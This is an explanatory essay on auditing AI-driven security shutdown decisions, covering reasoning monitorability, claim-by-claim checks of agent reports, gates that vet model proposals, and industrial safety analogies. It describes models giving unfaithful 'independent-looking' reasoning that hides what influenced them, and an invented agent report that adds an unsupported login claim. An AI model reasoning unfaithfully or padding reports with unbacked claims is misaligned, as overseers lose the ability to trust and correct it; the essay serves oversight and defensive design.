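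OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline in ordinary conditions to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra wrote at greater length, but it remained in two groups of tests. One concerned destructive actions, the category closest to a shutdown decision, and the other put a patient's opinion into medical questions. There the added material shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". However, Astra's final answers to the medical questions cited the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did, so the reasoning doesn't always disclose more than the final answer.

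OpenAI made these measurements itself, but they reflect poorly on its product, so it had little reason to exaggerate them. It also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. If an operator runs a security agent on such a model, a setting that saves time by shortening the reasoning may also remove much of what an auditor would later want to read.

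Models' reasoning may become harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped transformers alarmed several safety experts. This design passes information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes a word. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

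### Checking a report claim by claim

An auditor doesn't have to accept or reject an agent's account as a whole. The auditor can split it into separate claims, look for a logged event behind each one, and then test whether the decision changes without the evidence it cites. Suppose an agent files this invented report:

> At 14:02, a Word document on laptop 12 launched a hidden command. At 14:03, the laptop contacted an address on the blocklist. The same account then logged in to two file servers. No planned work was listed for this laptop. I isolated it to stop the intruder from spreading.

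| Claim | What the record contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A Word document launched a hidden command | A process event at 14:02:10 with Word as the parent program | Supported |
| The laptop contacted a blocklisted address | A connection at 14:03:05 and a copy of the blocklist entry | Supported |
| The account logged in to two file servers | A search for logins that returned no results | Unsupported |
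| No planned work was listed | A search of the change calendar that returned no results | Supported |
| The aim was to stop the intruder from spreading | No event can confirm an aim | Needs a test |

The login claim makes the report more convincing because it suggests that an attack is spreading beyond one suspicious laptop. But the agent had no evidence for the claim when it wrote the report. The search found no login, though one could still have taken place if the servers' sensors were offline.

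The auditor next checks whether the same claim appears in the reasoning before the isolation command. If it appears only in the report, it can't have caused the isolation, and the fault lies in the reporting. If it was already in the reasoning, the auditor can restart the agent from that point with a corrected sentence, such as "the search found no logins to other machines", and repeat the run many times. If the agent isolates the laptop in 95% of runs with the original sentence but 42% with the corrected one, the invented logins strongly influenced the decision. If the rate stays near 95%, the error made little difference, and the hidden command and the blocklisted address were probably enough for the agent to isolate the laptop.

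The same runs can test the stated aim. If the agent isolated the laptop to stop an intruder from spreading, it should isolate less often when the laptop has no route to other machines. If the rate doesn't change, the stated aim may be just boilerplate.

This procedure catches false claims more easily than omissions. Every statement in a report could be true while the report leaves out the senior analyst's remark that led the agent to disconnect the laptop. The auditor therefore also has to look at what the agent read but didn't cite, and remove the most likely influences one at a time to see whether the decision changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a colleague, Jordan, who stays late at work. A model judges this to be generous, but reverses its judgement when an edit adds that Jordan did so secretly. A faithful explanation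 of the second judgement should mention the secrecy, because nothing else in the input changed. Similarly, if deleting the analyst's remark makes the agent leave the laptop connected, a report that omits the remark is unfaithful.

Using a language model to match claims with events saves time but introduces another source of error. Young's two ways of judging whether a text acknowledges an influence gave different totals for the same cases. A claim about a login at a particular time is easier to check, but someone should still review a sample by hand, including claims the model marked as supported.

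### How people use explanations

An explanation can also mislead the analyst deciding whether to release the machine. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners about machine-learning tools. The practitioners thought explanations were useful for verifying a model and understanding an event, but found that existing methods often didn't fit the work they had to do next. They generally wanted machine learning to work alongside fixed rules rather than replace them, though they didn't always find the rules easier to interpret. Interviews with 18 people can't establish how common these problems are, or whether explanations lead to better decisions.

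In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve how well the person and the AI performed together. An analyst who reads a fluent report about laptop 12 may likewise leave it isolated without looking for the logins.

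Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) report a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their participants solved mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations made them less likely to accept wrong advice when checking the advice became much easier than solving the maze unaided. This may explain why studies disagree, since many explanations take as much effort to verify as the original problem takes to solve. For a security analyst, a link from each sentence of the report to the event behind it would probably help more than a better-written paragraph, because the sentence about the missing logins would have no link.

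## Designing shutdown decisions that can be checked

Replays, attribution scores and claim-by-claim checks all come after a model's decision, and each recovers only part of what produced it. An operator can avoid some of this work by writing down in advance the conditions for isolating a machine. An auditor can then check whether those conditions held.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should come from interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow how they reach a result. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

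Part of her argument is that an explanation matching a black box in every case could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a reader can't tell which. This is a strong objection to imitation models such as LIME's, but not to counterfactual tests, which run the real model.

The rest is empirical. Rudin says that when data come in tables with meaningful columns, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones, including boosted decision trees, one of the kinds Microsoft uses. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates. A program called CORELS found them by searching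 for the list of rules with the lowest value of:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also argues that people can't easily combine a black box's score with facts it leaves out. An analyst who knows about an approved file migration can't tell how much to discount a score of 0.96. If she had a list of rules, she could see that none of them includes planned work as a factor.

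She suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for some high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. For automatic isolation, a vendor could report how many of last year's isolations a short list of rules would also have made, and how many false isolations those rules would have added.

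### The objections

A difference of a percentage point in error rate matters a great deal when attacks are rare, though it may not matter much in Rudin's examples, which come from criminal justice, medicine and electricity networks. In the earlier example of a million machines with 100 under attack, 99% precision allowed about one false isolation. A simpler model that caught the same 90 attacks but misjudged 0.1% of healthy machines would wrongly isolate about 1,000. Its precision would be roughly 8%, even though the two models' overall accuracy would differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

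Readable models also take effort to build. Rudin acknowledges that searching for good rules is computationally hard and requires domain experts, whom many organisations lack. She replies that the experts' time costs less than using a flawed model. This argument is more convincing for a vendor protecting millions of customers' machines than for a company with a small security team.

Rules run quickly, so any delay comes from waiting for the evidence they require. Both alerts at QNET apparently concerned the same run of mshta.exe, so a rule that required a second, independent sign might not have triggered until the intruder reached another machine, which isolation is supposed to prevent.

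Attackers could also study published conditions and avoid them. Rudin argues that people can usually game a system only because it measures the wrong thing. If a credit score measures creditworthiness, people improve it by becoming more creditworthy. This argument holds for some security rules. Ransomware has to alter a lot of files, so an intruder who avoids doing so has given up much of the attack. The argument doesn't hold for a rule about mshta.exe, because the intruder can use another program. Nor does it hold for an exact limit, because someone who knows that 500 renamed files trigger isolation can stop at 499. Published conditions would also help an attacker who wants to trigger the defence deliberately, as in Enriquez's test. A vendor can reduce both risks by showing the rules to auditors and customers under a confidentiality agreement.

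### A model proposes and a gate decides

An operator can also keep the opaque model and take away its power to act. A gate, which is a short program that people can read, then stands between the model and the machines:

1. The model reads the telemetry and proposes one action on one target, in a fixed format.
2. The gate looks up the preconditions for that action.
3. It checks each precondition against records that it reads itself.
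4. If they all hold, it sends the command. If not, it refuses and records which one failed.

The gate must be the only program with the credentials to isolate a machine, or the model could bypass it. An invented gate for isolating office computers might have these preconditions:

| Precondition | Where the gate looks |
|---|---|
| The target is an office workstation | The company's list of machines |
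| Two alerts in the past ten minutes came from different raw events | The telemetry store |
| No planned work explains either alert | The change calendar |
| The software has isolated fewer than five machines in the past hour | The gate's own log |
| Staff have tested the release procedure this month | The record of rehearsals |

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests gates like this on an agent that handles airline bookings. Before the agent changes a reservation, the gate reads the database and checks, for example, whether the airline's rules allow a cancellation. The gates prevented a meaningful share of the cases in which the agent would have left a wrong booking without anyone noticing. But airlines have written rules and a database that settles most questions. A security gate can look up whether a machine is a workstation, but no database lists which machines are compromised.

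*SOCpilot* (2026) checks incident-response plans drafted by a language model and requires recorded approval for certain actions. It also makes containment mandatory when there is strong evidence of a reverse shell, a connection through which an intruder sends commands to a machine. Because the checker can add an isolation as well as block one, the decision record should show whether each isolation came from the model or from a rule. *CyberLLM* (2026), a system for vehicles, requires every input behind an action to come from an authenticated source. That would stop a forged message but not a wrong reading from a genuine sensor.

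If the model stays the same, a gate can't increase the number of false isolations. Zhang and colleagues prove this from the fact that a machine is isolated only if the model proposes it and the gate agrees:

P(model proposes and gate agrees) ≤ P(model proposes)

The proof doesn't cover missed attacks. Unless the gate also makes some actions mandatory, it can't reduce their number and may increase it. The proof also stops applying if the operator lowers the model's cut-off because they trust the gate.

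Gates suit some decision systems better than others. A fixed rule already works like a gate, although a separate gate can add outside facts such as the change calendar. A classifier's score becomes one of several preconditions that the gate checks. For a reinforcement-learning policy, engineers can remove forbidden actions from its options before it chooses. A language-model agent needs the most preparation, because someone first has to turn its prose into a proposal that a program can check.

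### The PocketAgents trials

Barbieri and colleagues built PocketAgents around this preparation. Each agent has a manifest, a file that lists the actions it may request and the fields its report must contain. The gate rejects a report with a missing field or an unlisted action. The researchers tested two agents, one that looks for an attacker's control server and one that looks for stolen data leaving the network. They tested only one action, blocking a network connection, which is milder than isolating a machine.

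In the 13 trials where the gate accepted a request to block, the attacker infected one machine and stole nothing. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. In one of the five, the agent made a valid decision not to act. The other four failed because the agent's final message did not contain a report in the required format. One of these agents had written eight properly formatted reports earlier in the session. The researchers chose not to accept earlier reports, because an agent may have changed its decision since writing them.

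The strict format therefore had a serious drawback in these trials, but the drawback may be temporary. GPT-4o mini produced three of the four rejected reports, and Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the other. GPT-5.2, the newest of the three models, produced an acceptable report in each of its six trials, though six trials are too few to establish a failure rate.

One trial shows why an operator might still want a language model behind the gate. A web server had two connections to the same outside address. One carried ordinary monitoring data, and the other linked a disguised program to the attacker. The agent asked to block only the second. A fixed rule based on the address would have either cut off the monitoring or missed the attack.

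The trials don't show how often PocketAgents would block something harmless, because every trial included an attack. The gate checked only the report's format and the requested action, so it would have passed a correctly formatted report that wrongly named a healthy server. A further check, run only after the trials, found that the target of each of the 13 blocks appeared in the telemetry the agent had retrieved, but a healthy server could easily appear there too.

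### What passing a gate proves

If the gate's code is sound, a pass proves that the stated preconditions held in the records the gate read. Those records could still be false, or the preconditions not strict enough.

The model may also influence which records the gate considers. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes a gate for business software that relies on a language model to gather the facts. The model's instructions require it to cite existing system data for every fact and forbid it to treat a missing record as a negative answer. Checking the citations should catch invented facts but not omitted ones. An agent could cite two real alerts and leave out the calendar entry that explains them. The gate in the table above avoids this by always searching the calendar itself, but it can't find an innocent explanation that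 its designers didn't think to look for.

A gate also doesn't explain why the model chose one machine over another. The operator can measure how much that matters by running the gate on every machine, including those the model didn't propose isolating. Suppose 40 machines met all the preconditions last month and the model proposed isolating 38 of them. The preconditions then explain almost all of the choice, and an auditor can concentrate on whether they were reasonable. If 2,000 machines met them and the model picked 38, the preconditions explain little of the choice, and the auditor still has to replay the model.

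### A defence policy built on a causal model

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed restricting the whole investigation, not just the final action. Their system first uses past telemetry to learn a causal graph, a diagram of which events lead to which others. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are statistically independent once it accounts for others. A second program combines the graph with a human-written list of investigation stages. It allows a move to the next stage only if the graph supports it, so the system can't go from a first alert to containment without gathering evidence.

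The system's two opposed reinforcement-learning policies choose among the allowed steps. One earns most of its reward for stopping threats and the other for opposing unjustified interventions.

The researchers tested the system on a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, recorded in a laboratory. They also removed one component at a time:

| Version | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
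| Full system | 1.8% |
| Without the cautious policy | 21.2% |
| Without the threat-stopping policy | 25.1% |
| Without the causal model | 59.4% |

The last row shows that this system depends heavily on its causal model, but other systems may not need one. The three ordinary detectors in the same study had rates between 8.4% and 11.2% without a causal model.

The dataset also makes the full system look more precise than it would be in use. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 99.7% and a catch rate of 96.1%. Together with the false-positive rate, these figures imply that the dataset had about six attacks for every harmless case. If only one case in 10,000 were an attack, the same catch and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 0.5%. The labels recorded only whether traffic was an attack, so the test could not show whether isolation was the right response.

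The paper's main guarantee limits the expected number of invalid steps, which are moves that the true causal graph would not allow. If the chance of an invalid step is at most ρ each time, the expected number in T steps is at most ρ × T. For example, if ρ is 2%, a ten-step investigation would have at most 0.2 invalid steps on average. But nobody knows the true graph, so an operator can't measure ρ directly. The design also assumes that an attacker can't corrupt every source of telemetry at once.

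An auditor would gain a record of the stages that came before an isolation. But the graph shows how events on the network caused one another, not what caused the decision. Two neural networks still choose among the allowed steps, and their choices are as hard to explain as before.

### Permitted, evidenced and reversible

SecODD, the framework from Kang and colleagues, moves attention away from the model's reasoning. It borrows an idea from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only on certain roads and in certain conditions. An organisation declares the conditions under which its defence software may act alone. The paper gives this example:

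| | Software may act alone | Software may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test machines and sandboxed accounts | Customer-facing services and powerful production accounts |
| Times | Normal supervised operation | Maintenance, migrations and change freezes |
| Data | Public and internal | Sensitive personal data and trade secrets |
| Actions | Alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation |

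The software is always in one of four control states. In the first it is only allowed to advise, in the second it is allowed to take actions that staff can undo within a set time, in the third it is allowed to take pre-authorised high-impact actions that staff must review afterwards, and in the fourth it takes no action.

After an incident, an auditor marks four checks as pass or fail: permission, surviving evidence, timely human intervention and rehearsed recovery. The evidence check counts items without weighting them by importance. If 40 items are required, a record missing both the score and the triggering alert could still meet the default threshold of 95%.

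The paper applies the checks to two invented incidents. One is the file migration described earlier. In the other, a computer's clock drifts after maintenance, so the time-based codes that employees use to log in stop working. The software mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation. The revocation fails the permission check, because the declared conditions don't cover clock drift, and the intervention check, because the software requests approval only after acting. Kang and colleagues call these results illustrative and have not tested whether two auditors would agree about a real incident.

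They also give a formula for how much responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the software:

L = α × (1 if the action was not permitted) + β × (1 − chance of timely intervention) + γ × (1 if a due-care condition failed)

The organisation or its regulator sets the weights α, β and γ. The due-care conditions include a tamper-evident log and rehearsed recovery. No term depends on whether an attack was under way, so a permitted isolation gets the same result whether the machine was healthy or compromised.

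SecODD therefore replaces the question of whether the reasoning was right with whether the action was permitted. This is practical because an auditor can establish within days, without the vendor's model, whether the company had authorised isolating a machine and could reverse it. For a laptop that was offline for ten minutes, that may be all anyone needs to know. But a pharmacy that lost a day's orders would still want to know whether there was good reason to suspect an intruder, which the permission check doesn't establish. An organisation could also pass the check every time by permitting every action.

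The framework comes closer to answering the original question if the permission specifies the required evidence, as Kang and colleagues' rule does when it requires two independent signs of ransomware. The auditor can then check whether the signs were present and use past incidents to judge whether two such signs are usually enough.

### What industrial safety systems do differently

Nuclear plants and electricity grids have relied on automatic shutdowns for decades. A reactor protection system measures the same quantity through several separate channels and shuts the reactor down if enough of them agree. Suppose each of three channels has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real emergency, and the errors are independent:

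| Channels that must agree | False shutdown | Missed emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Two-out-of-three voting makes both kinds of error much rarer than they are with a single channel, but the benefit shrinks quickly if the channels can fail together. If a tenth of each channel's false alarms come from a fault that affects all three, the chance of a false shutdown rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%.

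Engineers have to test these systems while the plant is running, and testing changes how many channels must agree to shut the reactor down. *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), a web page by the test equipment seller Curtiss-Wright, explains that some plants put the tested channel into its alarm state, so that any one of the other three can shut the reactor down, while others bypass it, so that two of the remaining three must agree. *Reactor Trips at Turkey Point Units 3 and 4* (1979), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice, reports that a voltage spike on a second channel shut down Unit 4 during such a test.

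The NRC's *Issue 112* assesses changes to the testing rules that would cause fewer unnecessary shutdowns but leave the protection system available slightly less of the time. The changes would reduce the risk of core damage from unnecessary shutdowns but increase the risk of core damage from a failure to shut down. An operator who adds preconditions to a gate makes a similar trade-off, usually without calculating how much either risk changes.

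Nuclear plants also have stricter rules than EDR for what happens after a shutdown. The NRC's *Generic Letter 83-28*, issued after failures of automatic shutdown at the Salem nuclear plant, calls for plants to understand fully the causes of an unscheduled shutdown before they restart. Under the NRC's review criteria, at least one recorder should monitor every variable needed to find the cause. A company can't leave a hospital computer isolated until an inquiry ends, but it could release the computer at once and suspend the software's authority over similar machines until someone has found the cause.

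Grid companies must also classify their protection systems' mistakes. When equipment disconnects part of the grid, NERC's *PRC-004-6 — Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, a North American reliability standard, gives the owner 120 days to determine whether the equipment caused a misoperation. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* gives a misoperation rate of 4.55% for the western grid, but notes that the rate doesn't fully reflect how serious the mistakes were. The rate isn't comparable with Microsoft's 99% precision, because a misoperation is any failure to perform as desired. But EDR vendors could also work to a common standard and publish the results, as grid owners do.

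The voting arithmetic transfers worst to cyber-defence because it assumes that faults occur at random, whereas an intruder can choose which sensors to deceive. Someone who controls two of three inputs can force or prevent a shutdown, however reliable each sensor normally is. If EDR software treated missing data as an emergency, as the Hatch plant's safety systems did, an intruder could take machines out of use by blocking their sensor data. A reactor is also generally safer when it is shut down, which isn't true of a server that a hospital needs to treat patients.

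### Actions that need less proof

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show, from high-stakes ones, where a single false positive may be too many. Isolation can be either, depending on the machine and on how long it lasts. Let p be the chance that a machine is compromised, H the harm an attack would do if nobody stopped it, and C the cost of isolating a healthy machine. If isolation stops the attack completely, it is worthwhile when:

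p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose H is 10,000 and a mistaken isolation lasts eight hours and costs 800, in the same units. The software then needs to be at least 7.4% sure before isolating the machine. A one-hour limit that cuts the cost to 100 lowers this threshold to about 1%. For a server whose isolation costs 50,000, the threshold is 83%. A time limit doesn't remove an intruder, though, so if nobody examines the machine within the hour, the attack may resume, and the isolation will have prevented much less than H.

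The calculation also depends on whether staff can undo the action. Kang and colleagues would require rehearsals, and would suspend the software's authority if one failed or took too long. An action can also be undone when nobody wants it to be. Microsoft warns that a program that keeps every active employee's account enabled may restore an account that Defender disabled during an attack.

Exclusion lists suit machines where C is very high. If the software can't isolate a server, nobody has to prove afterwards that isolating it was right. But an intruder who learns which machines are on the list can hide on them, and they are often the most valuable. Microsoft advises customers to exclude only a limited number of devices from automated containment. A company could instead have an on-call person decide whether to isolate these machines, based on the software's recommendations, provided that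 person can respond fast enough.

A silent trial, like Microsoft's audit mode, provides evidence before the AI is allowed to shut down any machines. Testing the final verdicts this way takes a long time. If 300 in a row prove correct, the operator can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but a company with 20 isolations a year would need 15 years to collect them. A gate's preconditions are quicker to test because they apply to every machine every day. If 30 machines meet them in a quiet month, staff can examine all 30 and find out which precondition is too loose. Quiet months don't show how the gate would respond to someone trying to trigger it, so Kang and colleagues require staged attacks as well as silent trials.
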